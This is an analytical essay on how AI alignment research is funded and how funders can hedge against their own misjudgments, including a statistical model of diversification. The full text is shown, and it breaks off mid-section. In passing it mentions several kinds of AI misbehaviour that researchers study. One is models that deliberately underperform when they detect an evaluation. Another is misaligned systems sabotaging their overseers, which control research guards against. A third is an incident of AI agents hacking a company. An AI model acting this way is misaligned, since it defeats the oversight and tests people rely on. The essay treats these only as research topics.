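# Diversification as insurance against alignment funders' own errors of judgment

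## Who decides which alignment research gets funded, and how they can be wrong

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what they should, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The companies that build such systems do a good deal of alignment research themselves. Much of the rest depends on a small number of rich philanthropists and on grantmakers, the people or organisations that decide which projects receive a donor's money. Grantmakers have to choose between lines of research whose worth nobody can yet measure, and some of their choices will be mistaken. Donors can get a kind of insurance against these mistakes by paying for research that their own advisers rank second or fifth, or by letting other people do some of the ranking. The drawback is that a dollar moved away from the best-looking project does less good if that project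 really was the best.

### Agendas and framings

An alignment agenda is a line of research meant to make AI systems do what they should. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue by the group Arb Research, sorts about 800 links into dozens of agendas. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the catalogue still shows how little some agendas have in common. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on concepts such as agency and decision-making, which its researchers hope to use in plans for aligning a superintelligence. Control researchers assume that early powerful systems are misaligned and working against their overseers, and look for ways to get useful work from them while blocking sabotage. Pragmatic interpretability, as the catalogue's companion website describes it, applies light tools to the insides of existing models to catch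 specific faults, such as a hidden goal.

Which of these a grantmaker considers worth funding depends on their alignment framing, their view of what the alignment problem consists of. A grantmaker who believes that nobody understands goal-directed reasoning well enough to build it safely will see agent foundations as the central task and a tool that finds faults in this year's models as a distraction. One who expects dangerous systems to resemble this year's models will rank the tool above agent foundations. One who expects the first attempt at alignment to fail may prefer control, which does not depend on alignment succeeding. The three could disagree in this way even if they read the same proposals with equal care and agreed about how competent the applicants are.

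The premises can be specific. Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists about ten assumptions behind the hope that it will help. One is that deception is hard for models without practice, and another is that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. A grantmaker who rejects either assumption has little reason to fund steering, even if the team is good.

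A grantmaker's framing can even determine whether a project looks helpful or harmful. The essay *Legible vs. illegible AI safety problems* divides safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and policymakers can readily understand, and illegible ones, which they overlook or cannot follow. It argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains open, so solving that problem brings the release forward while the illegible problems are still unsolved. The essay concludes that work on legible problems has low or even negative expected value. A grantmaker persuaded by this argument would reject as harmful proposals that most of the field would call useful.

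### How a grant gets decided

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field, and it publishes its procedure. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* has five stages, some of which its funds may skip:

1. An investigator on the staff identifies a possible grantee, holds a first conversation and writes up the idea for senior colleagues. Coefficient finds most of its grantees this way, though it also runs some open calls.
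2. The investigator looks into the case for the work, typically for one to three months.
3. Senior staff read a fuller write-up and decide whether to approve, usually within a week or two.
4. An outside body that holds the money carries out legal checks. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this point go ahead.
5. The investigator follows up, and may start a new investigation when the grant comes up for renewal.

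So by the third stage, the funder has already judged whether the grant is worth making, and the person who found the grantee usually also argues for the grant.

Few people take part in these decisions, by design. In an early account of its process, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued for keeping the number of decision-makers as small as possible. It reasoned that if a larger group had to understand the case for every grant, grants that rest on specialised knowledge or thin evidence would suffer. At that time each grant needed the agreement of two named leaders. By September 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needed active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety,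 staff approved $10 million towards it. They also approved $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution describes its goal as "higher-confidence alignment", which is also a framing that makes sense if one thinks existing methods give too little assurance.

Funders' staff seek outside advice when they cannot judge the work alone. The best-documented case concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on agent foundations. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy recent results. Four technical advisers divided up the written papers, two to each. Two of the advisers, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed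 papers as outsiders, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000.

The following year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the change largely to one very positive review of a single line of MIRI's work, by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions on balance. Changing its mind on new evidence may have been sensible, but it also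 meant that a large grant depended on who happened to read the papers.

### Who has the money

Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals publicly, keeps a list of funders. The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November 2026, and many are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | How it finds or judges grants |
|---|---|---|---|
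| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly its own staff's research |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No application route for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advice to major donors, plus its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Mostly its own staff's research |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pooled fund; no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Rounds judged by part-time evaluators |
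| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Rounds judged by part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Fast grants; no open application |

Five smaller funders on the list expect to give between $4 million and $20 million each. Coefficient accounts for roughly seven-tenths of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total. These totals count some money twice because some of the funders give to one another. Some funders also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient's money, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

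None of these figures isolates alignment research, and Coefficient Giving's $409 million includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. By its own count, Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Far larger sums may follow. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. He also cites an estimate that leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended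 giving. It is unclear how much of this would go to alignment research. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price could fall before then. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, notes that Anthropic plans to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving.

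If a good part of the money reaches the field, a small number of funders will probably distribute it. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two likely main channels. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by Coefficient's AI staff, estimates that a single new hire would make more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One grantmaker's mistaken view of a research agenda can therefore cost that agenda more than most smaller funders have to give.

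### Two kinds of error

Suppose five friends guess how long a drive will take. Their guesses range from an hour and forty minutes to two hours and twenty, and average about two hours. Some of that spread is noise, error that differs from judge to judge and shrinks when independent judgments are averaged. But the drive takes three hours because a bridge is closed, and all five friends used the same map, which does not show the closure. The missing hour is shared bias, an error that a group of judges have in common and that averaging does not remove. Fifty friends with the same map would be more confident in the two-hour estimate, but it would still be an hour too low.

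A funder can measure the noise in its evaluations by giving the same proposal to several people and comparing their judgments. It needs several judgments because, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out in an interview recounted in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, nobody can identify noise in a single one. This comparison doesn't reveal a bias that all the evaluators share, because they could agree either because they are right or because they share the same mistaken assumptions, and nobody can tell which until the judgments are tested against results.

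The MIRI review probably contained some of each, though it is hard to say how much. The reviewers disagreed sharply about one of the papers, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. These differences may be noise, or he may have understood something the others had missed. Nearly all the advisers agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten years later, that condition looks much more likely to hold than it did, which counts in the advisers' favour but does not settle whether they were right about how little agent foundations would help in that case. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the poor reviews carried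 little information, and a dozen more from similar reviewers would have added little.

### Why experience corrects so little

Alignment funders have more trouble discovering their mistakes than funders in many other fields. A vaccine's backers can learn from a trial that it does not work, but alignment research is aimed at systems that mostly do not exist yet, so the decisive test of an agenda may come years after the grant, or too late to be useful. Good behaviour in present systems is ambiguous evidence, since a model may behave well because it recognises a test. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a line of work on whether models deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If powerful systems turn out to be safe, it will be hard to tell which agenda deserves the credit, or whether the problem was easier than people feared.

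In the meantime, funders see only grantees' activity. Coefficient Giving does not require formal reports by default, but its investigators commonly check in with grantees every six months to ask about progress and difficulties. These check-ins can reveal that a team is failing to deliver, but they are unlikely to show that a productive team is working on the wrong problem. Learning from rejected proposals is even harder, because many never become projects.

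Funders do get some feedback, though not much. Coefficient's staff say they have learned from watching their grants for more than a decade, helped by a funder's access to private information about grantees and their impact. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the early AI bets had "aged really well". He was commenting on the news that OpenAI had called in Redwood Research, a control research group that Coefficient helped to start, to analyse an incident in which AI agents hacked another company. That is fair evidence that Redwood is competent and trusted, but not that control procedures would hold against a far more capable system. People can also disagree about how a grant looks in hindsight. A commenter on Coefficient's recruiting post thought that its old grant to OpenAI now looked "fairly terrible".

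### Spreading money and spreading decisions

People who worry about funders' mistakes often call for "diversification". The word covers two remedies that can be used separately, funding several research agendas and dividing funding decisions among several judges.

The first MIRI grant diversified funding without needing a new decision-maker. The people who doubted the research decided to grant $500,000 anyway, partly because their doubts might be wrong and partly because they wanted a wider range of approaches in the field. Spreading money this way gives some protection even against an error that every adviser shares, provided that the neglected agenda is visible enough for someone to put it on the list of candidates.

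Adding judges, however, can leave the money more concentrated. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small grantmaker, explains in *Our grantmaking process* that its fund managers score each application from -5 to +5 and approve it if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. If one manager scores an application +5 and three others score it +1, it averages 2 and fails, while an application that all four score +3 passes. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes any agenda that only one manager's framing favours. Other arrangements allow projects with minority support to be funded. Regranting gives chosen individuals budgets to spend on their own judgment. In the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses, evaluators state how much each further dollar to an applicant is worth, and an algorithm turns these valuations into grants.

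Adding more judges also takes time and perhaps expertise. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why Coefficient should be short of grantmakers when that fund takes on temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it doesn't and the fund should stop. Coefficient's side replied that the fund's evaluators respond to applications, whereas its own new staff would spend much of their time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more time and context. This is a good reply for founding new organisations, but a weaker one for renewals and ordinary applications, which Coefficient also handles and which a part-time outsider could presumably assess.

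So funders need to decide separately how much to use each of the two remedies. Putting a tenth of a budget into agendas that the funder's advisers dislike is inexpensive insurance if the advisers are often wrong about agendas; otherwise it wastes money. Giving a tenth of the decisions to other judges helps only to the extent that those judges make different mistakes.

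## A model of how much to spread money when evaluations are noisy

If each further dollar does as much good as the one before, a funder who cannot tell which of two agendas is better makes a mistake by splitting the money between them, even if it seems prudent. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* compares this to choosing between two kinds of lottery ticket, one with a 60% chance of winning and the other with a 50% chance. The second might win while the first loses, but every dollar a buyer moves from the first kind to the second lowers the expected winnings.

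*The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof that a small donor should give everything to one charity, however many there are to choose from. If the good done varies smoothly with the amounts given, each charity's returns are nearly constant over a small enough sum, so the donor does the most good by giving it all to the charity with the highest return per dollar. A donor who is uncertain about the returns should give everything to the charity with the highest expected return. So under constant returns, a funder who wants to maximise expected value should give everything to the top-rated agenda, however noisy the rating, because that agenda is still the best guess even though noise makes it less likely to be the best.

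People resist this conclusion in several ways. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, announced a fund that gives across causes, it wrote that "epistemic and normative humility both point toward diversification". Humility about the facts doesn't favor diversification by itself, though diminishing returns, which the announcement also mentions, do. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* sets out the case for full concentration, then defends some spreading in the spirit of averaging over several models, which its author calls somewhat ad hoc. If every model has constant returns, averaging them gives no reason to spread, because an average of straight lines is a straight line. A donor could also be risk-averse and prefer a smaller but surer benefit. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that risk aversion has no place in choices that affect other people's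 welfare. Anyone who disagrees with him has a reason to diversify that the model below leaves out.

The two remaining reasons to spread money are diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar given to an agenda does less good than the one before, and the chance to learn from the funded work.

### Why further dollars do less good

Nobody knows even roughly how hard some research problems are. In an essay on such problems, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of writing down a concrete description of human values. Suppose the effort needed is somewhere between x and y, and every doubling in that range is equally likely to contain the amount needed. The chance of success after spending z is then log(z/x) / log(y/x). Going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much to that chance as going from $2 million to $4 million, so returns are logarithmic.

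A whole field can behave in the same way. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagines many problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and are largely unrelated to their benefits. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each order of magnitude of difficulty yields about as much benefit as the last but takes ten times the resources. This pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery is worth far more than the next. Both exceptions matter for alignment because some agendas have only a handful of researchers, and their supporters hope for a single decisive result.

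Returns can also diminish faster or slower than this. In the usual formula, the value of the last dollar is proportional to spending raised to the power −η. Returns are constant when η is 0 and logarithmic when η is 1, in which case doubling the spending halves the value of the last dollar. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives the formula by assuming that a funder takes the best opportunities first and that their cost-effectiveness follows a power law. It also reports that Coefficient Giving has used an η of 0.375 for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, and logarithmic returns "by default" for grantmaking.

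Research probably belongs nearer the logarithmic end. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) contrasts two hypothetical charities. One distributes bednets, and its cost-effectiveness falls from 1,100 for the first $10 million to 1,000 for the next. The other researches malaria treatments and runs short of specialists to hire, so its cost-effectiveness falls from 2,000 to 500. Taken literally, these numbers imply an η of about 0.07 for bednets and 0.68 for research. But Berger and Favaloro invented them to illustrate a point, and a single organisation runs out of people to hire sooner than a whole research agenda does.

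### Two agendas and one budget

Suppose the logarithm of an agenda's true value has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An agenda one standard deviation above the middle is then about 2.7 times as valuable as a typical one. Evaluators give each agenda a score equal to its true log value plus an error with variance 1.5, so the scores have a variance of 2.5. The reliability r, the share of this variance that reflects real differences in value, is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

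For a funder who knows this, the best estimate of the log value of an agenda that scores +1 is r × score, or +0.4, rather than +1, because part of a high score is usually luck. Pulling an estimate towards the average in this way is called shrinkage, and the less reliable the scores are, the more the estimate should shrink.

Now let returns be logarithmic, so that x dollars given to an agenda of value v do v × log(x) of good. The last dollar given to that agenda adds v/x. To do the most good, the funder has to make the last dollar equally useful everywhere in expectation, which means giving each agenda money in proportion to its expected value. With a normal distribution, that expected value is exp(r × score + (1 − r)/2). The second term is the same for every agenda with equally reliable scores, so it cancels out and leaves a simple rule:

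share of the budget ∝ exp(r × score)

If two agendas score +1 and −1, a funder who takes the scores at face value, as if r were 1, believes the first is 7.4 times as valuable as the second and splits the money 88/12. With shrinkage, the ratio of expected values falls to 2.2 and the split becomes 69/31.

The waste from a wrong split is the fraction of the budget that a funder could have lost and still done as much good by splitting the rest correctly. If p stands for the best shares and w for the actual ones, this fraction is 1 − exp(−Σ p log(p/w)). The face-value split wastes about 12% of the budget and an equal split about 7%, so at this level of noise, ignoring the scores does less harm than taking them at face value. Small departures from the best split matter little, since any split between 60/40 and 80/20 wastes less than 4%.

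With r at 0.4, equal shares beat face value unless two agendas' scores are at least about four points apart, and more than nine in ten random pairs are closer than that. With a great many agendas and the same r, equal shares waste 18% and face value wastes 36%. The dividing line in that case is exactly r = 0.5. When less than half of the variation in scores is real, a funder does better to ignore the scores than to take them literally, but shrinking them is better than either.

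Gavin and Jan, in *We can do better than argmax*, recommend a rule of the same form on more general grounds. They criticise the habit of putting everything into the top-ranked option and propose a "softmax", which gives each option a weight proportional to the exponential of how good it seems. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the rule spreads money. They suggest starting with a high temperature and lowering it as knowledge improves, but leave the level to judgment. In the two-agenda model the temperature is η/r, or 2.5 in the example, so anyone who can estimate the reliability and the curvature can calculate it.

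### What changes the split

In the table, the two scores stay at +1 and −1 while the other inputs vary. When η is not 1, the best shares are proportional to exp(r × score / η).

| Reliability r | Curvature η | Best split | Face-value split | Wasted by face value | Wasted by equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 60/40 | 88/12 | 23% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 69/31 | 88/12 | 12% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 77/23 | 88/12 | 5% | 14% |
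| 0.8 | 1 | 83/17 | 88/12 | 1% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 89/11 | 99.5/0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 60/40 | 73/27 | 8% | 4% |

How quickly returns diminish matters as much as how noisy the scores are. If alignment agendas could absorb money as easily as GiveWell's charities, the best split would be 89/11 even with scores this unreliable, and a funder who gave everything to the top agenda would waste only about 6.5%. A funder who favours concentration can therefore accept that ratings are poor but argue that good agendas still have plenty of room for money.

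Nobody has measured these inputs for alignment agendas. Experiments in which several reviewers judge the same proposals give some idea of reliability, but they mostly concern other fields and single projects, and they miss errors that all the reviewers share. The curvature is a guess by analogy. Rethink Priorities has built tools for dividing a charitable budget, and *An introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* lists cost curves among the key uncertainties in one of them. Economists who study the total budget face a similar gap. The model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) depends on what fraction of the avoidable risk would be removed by spending a year's entire GDP. Jones uses 0.5 as his baseline and tries values from 0 to 0.99, nearly the whole possible range.

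The spread of true values is just as uncertain. If the standard deviation of log value were 2 instead of 1, with errors and scores scaled to match, the best split would be 83/17. Gavin and Jan similarly say that backing the top option is much less bad if a few options are far better than the rest. Many alignment funders believe that research is like this. They may be right, but they would still need to identify the exceptional agendas.

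Two further assumptions could fail. Because a logarithm needs a positive number, no agenda in the model can do harm, but some people think certain safety research does. The model also adds up the agendas' contributions as if none depended on another. Gavin and Jan distinguish crises that have a single decisive solution from crises in which, say, eight out of ten pieces must be in place. If alignment is of the second kind, a neglected piece is worth much more than its score, and a funder should spread money more widely.

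### What a funder could learn by spreading

The chance to learn which agenda is better can justify some spreading even under constant returns. In the example, the lower-scoring agenda has a 23% chance of being the better one. If the funder could find out which was better before spending next year's budget, the expected value of that budget would rise by about 9%. A funder with two equal annual budgets could therefore afford to put up to a sixth of the first into the lower-scoring agenda, provided that doing so was sure to show which agenda was better. With more years ahead, the funder could afford to put in more.

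Gavin and Jan give exploration much weight because a funder who always backs the current favourite may stay with a mediocre option permanently. But an alignment grant seldom settles whether its agenda will help with much more capable systems, so a year of funding may barely change the 23%. The case for spreading alignment money therefore has to rest mainly on diminishing returns.

### Why the best-looking agenda disappoints

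Shrinkage also corrects an error that arises whenever someone picks the highest of several estimates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest one is probably highest partly because of luck.

Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced their original figures after a reader's comment led them to an error in their simulation. When the true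 values lie one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%.

The effect is larger in the alignment example because error accounts for more of the variation in scores than true value does. The highest of ten scores would average about 2.4, while the true log value of that agenda would average about 1.0. An agenda that appeared eleven times as good as a typical one would usually be less than three times as good.

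The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is in the overoptimistic estimate, and the choice itself may still be the best available. If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so under constant returns the funder would back the same agenda with or without it. With diminishing returns, the size of the estimate also matters, and an inflated estimate leads the funder to give an agenda money that would do more good elsewhere.

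When some scores are less reliable than others, they can put projects in the wrong order. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charitable projects, half of them well evidenced and half speculative. Both kinds were equally good on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-evidenced projects and 200 for the speculative ones. Picking the project with the highest estimate meant picking a speculative one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A funder who ignored the speculative half would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

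Smith and Winkler's correction solves the problem in the simulation. It multiplies each estimate's distance from the prior average by the reliability, 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²), which is 0.8 for the well-evidenced projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones. An estimate of 250 lives for a well-evidenced project becomes 200, and a speculative project would need an estimate of 1,000 lives to match it.

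The correction pulls estimates towards the average, so it raises low scores as well as lowering high ones. It is therefore not a reason for alignment funders to mark down speculative agendas across the board. Suppose that evaluators understand one agenda so poorly that its score has a reliability of only 0.1, and another well enough for a reliability of 0.4. The poorly understood agenda should get about two-thirds as much money as the other if both score +2, but about 1.6 times as much if both score −1. A bad review from people who cannot judge the work is weak evidence against it, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could fairly have said about some of its reviewers in 2016.

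The correction is harder to apply in practice. As titotal notes, evaluators never observe the true values, so they cannot separate the spread of values from the spread of errors. They may also have partly corrected for the curse already by scrutinising their top candidates more closely. GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the curse, partly for such reasons, but it does multiply the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups of a single experiment. Someone who rates alignment agendas has no such experiment to discount and has to guess both spreads, and a bad guess could make the allocation worse than the uncorrected one.

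### Equal shares in finance

Investors have long tried to calculate the best way to split their money from noisy estimates. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 portfolio-choice models on seven sets of financial data. They compared each model with an equal split across all assets, using data not used to make the estimates. None of the models consistently beat the equal split on any of three measures, one of which was the Sharpe ratio, the return per unit of risk. They concluded that errors in the estimates had more than offset the gains from optimizing. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the exercise and found that the equal split was still hard to beat.

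Equal shares also beat the face-value split in the two-agenda example. An alignment funder has less evidence than an investor with decades of monthly returns, which strengthens the parallel. But investors spread money to reduce risk, while the funder does so because returns diminish. Markets also narrow the differences between assets, because an asset that everyone expects to do well becomes expensive. For a promising agenda, the only comparable effect comes from other funders' money, which reduces the value of giving more. If the best agendas are many times better than the average, equal shares could waste a lot of money.

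An equal split also depends on how the funder counts agendas. A fund manager can take a list of assets from an exchange, but there is no agreed list of alignment agendas. If a funder recognises ten agendas, interpretability gets 10% of the money. If the funder instead lists five kinds of interpretability separately, they get 36% between them, even though the research is the same. The exponential rule shares this weakness. Promising every agenda an equal share would also soon prompt researchers to propose many new ones. So the finding from finance is a good reason to distrust finely calculated allocations, but not to fund everything on a list equally.

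### Leaving diversification to others

A small funder may object that none of this applies to them, because others already fund the rest. Giving What We Can agrees that the world should try many approaches. It advises a donor to count a charity's part in that effort among its merits, and then to give everything to the charity that comes out best.

The model supports this, though it can favor putting a funder's whole budget into the lower-scoring agenda. Suppose other funders have taken the scores at face value and split their money 88/12. A newcomer who shrinks the scores expects a dollar to do 3.3 times as much good in the lower-scoring agenda, because so little money has gone there. The newcomer should give only to that agenda until the new money reaches about 28% of what the others gave. A funder therefore needs to split its own budget only if it has more than about a fifth of the combined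 total. Most alignment funders fall well below that share, but Coefficient Giving expects to provide a little over half of the 2026 money on Manifund's list.

So a small funder can diversify the field by concentrating its own grants, as long as it looks at where money has already gone and not only at the ratings. The reference entry *Philanthropic diversification* notes that if everyone gives at once to the charity they believe is best, their combined donations may be large enough for returns to diminish, and the result is worse than if they had coordinated. Gavin and Jan think this happens in practice, because people cannot work out the best option for themselves and so rely on "cached calculations from a few central estimators".

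Funders can fix the crowding by telling one another what they plan to give, but this doesn't correct errors in the ratings. If ten funders coordinate perfectly but all take the same inflated scores at face value, they will together split their money 88/12 and waste 12% of it. Each will see that others already support the lower-scoring agenda and find no reason to give it more.

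## Why more advisers do not remove a shared bias

A funder who distrusts one set of scores can ask more people to score the agendas. If the advisers erred independently, the average of five scores would have a fifth of the error variance of a single score. But people who advise on alignment may have learned the subject from one another, so the benefit of a sixth adviser depends largely on how much that adviser's errors overlap with those of the first five.

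### Counting advisers whose errors overlap

Suppose each of n advisers makes an error with variance σ², and any two advisers' errors have correlation ρ. To get the variance of their average error, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent advisers would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of fully independent judges who would be as accurate together as the actual group:

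m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, m equals n, and when ρ is 1, m is 1 however many advisers the funder asks. For values of ρ in between, m rises towards 1/ρ as n grows but never reaches it. With a correlation of 0.25, a thousand advisers are worth slightly less than four independent ones.

In the classic treatment, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. Because this result was unexpected, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) set out to explain it intuitively.

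Measuring ρ requires a task with known answers. Some of the clearest recent figures come from panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these unanimous errors came from seeing a contradiction too readily. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges on e-commerce data, equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one from a family already on the panel. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

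Nobody can do the same calculation for alignment advisers, because nobody knows the right answers. The advisers could be more or less independent of one another than language models are.

### Five advisers and two agendas

In the two-agenda example, each evaluator's error had a variance of 1.5. Suppose 0.5 of this is shared bias and the remaining 1 is noise. The correlation between two advisers' errors is then 0.5/1.5, or one third. The bias matters here only if it differs between agendas, for example if the advisers all overrate one and underrate the other. If they overrated both by the same amount, the split would stay the same.

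Five such advisers are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4/3), or about 2.1, independent advisers. Their average score has an error variance of 0.5 + 1/5 = 0.7, which gives a reliability of 1/1.7, or 0.59. If the two agendas' average scores are +1 and −1, the funder should split the money 76/24. A funder who thinks the advisers are independent calculates an error variance of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.77, and splits the money 82/18.

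| Advisers | Effective number | True reliability of the average | Right split | Split if thought independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 69/31 | 69/31 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 73/27 | 76/24 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.59 | 76/24 | 82/18 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.65 | 78/22 | 87/13 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 0.67 | 79/21 | 88/12 |

If a funder knew that the true scores were +1 and −1, an 88/12 split would be justified. If its advisers all share the bias, it should go no further than 79/21, however many it consults, and the first few advisers account for most of the shift from 69/31 to 79/21.

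The overconfidence itself wastes fairly little of the budget. Splitting 82/18 when 76/24 is right wastes about 1%, and even the funder with unlimited advisers wastes only about 3%. The waste grows if more of the error is shared. With a shared bias of 1 and noise of 0.5, five advisers justify only a 72/28 split, and an 82/18 split wastes 3%. The funder loses more from the information that the extra advisers failed to provide, and cannot recover that loss by adjusting the shares.

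### Majority votes on misleading evidence

Many funding decisions are closer to a yes or no than to a score, and the best-known argument for asking many people is about such votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

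Voters who never speak to each other can still err together because they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Secret ballots therefore don't make them independent in the required sense. Dietrich and List's *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2002) gives the example of a hair from an innocent person that the wind blows onto a crime scene. The hair will mislead a thousand jurors as surely as twelve. The paper proves that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the reliability of its majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

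Suppose the shared evidence points the right way 75% of the time, and each adviser reads it correctly 70% of the time. Each adviser is then right 60% of the time, counting the cases where misreading misleading evidence gives the right answer. A majority of five is right 67% of the time, almost as often as if the advisers' errors were independent. A majority of 101 is right 75% of the time, and adding more advisers will not improve on that. The shared evidence therefore makes little difference to a small panel, but it limits how much confidence a funder can gain by enlarging the panel.

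The effective number of judges does not fully capture this ceiling. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a majority vote has an irreducible error rate only if something the voters share can make each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared factor only makes a question harder, lowering everyone's accuracy from 70% to 55%, the majority of a large enough group still finds the answer, but the group has to be larger. The alignment cases to worry about are therefore those in which a framing leads competent people to the wrong answer, rather than those in which everyone is somewhat confused.

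A shared bias is not a reason to prefer small panels. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem with more defensible assumptions, in which large groups are fallible but still more accurate than small ones.

### Why agreement cannot expose the bias

Two advisers' scores for the same agenda both contain its true value and the shared bias. Subtracting one score from the other cancels these and leaves only the difference between the two advisers' noise. In the example, that difference has a variance of 2, however large the shared bias is.

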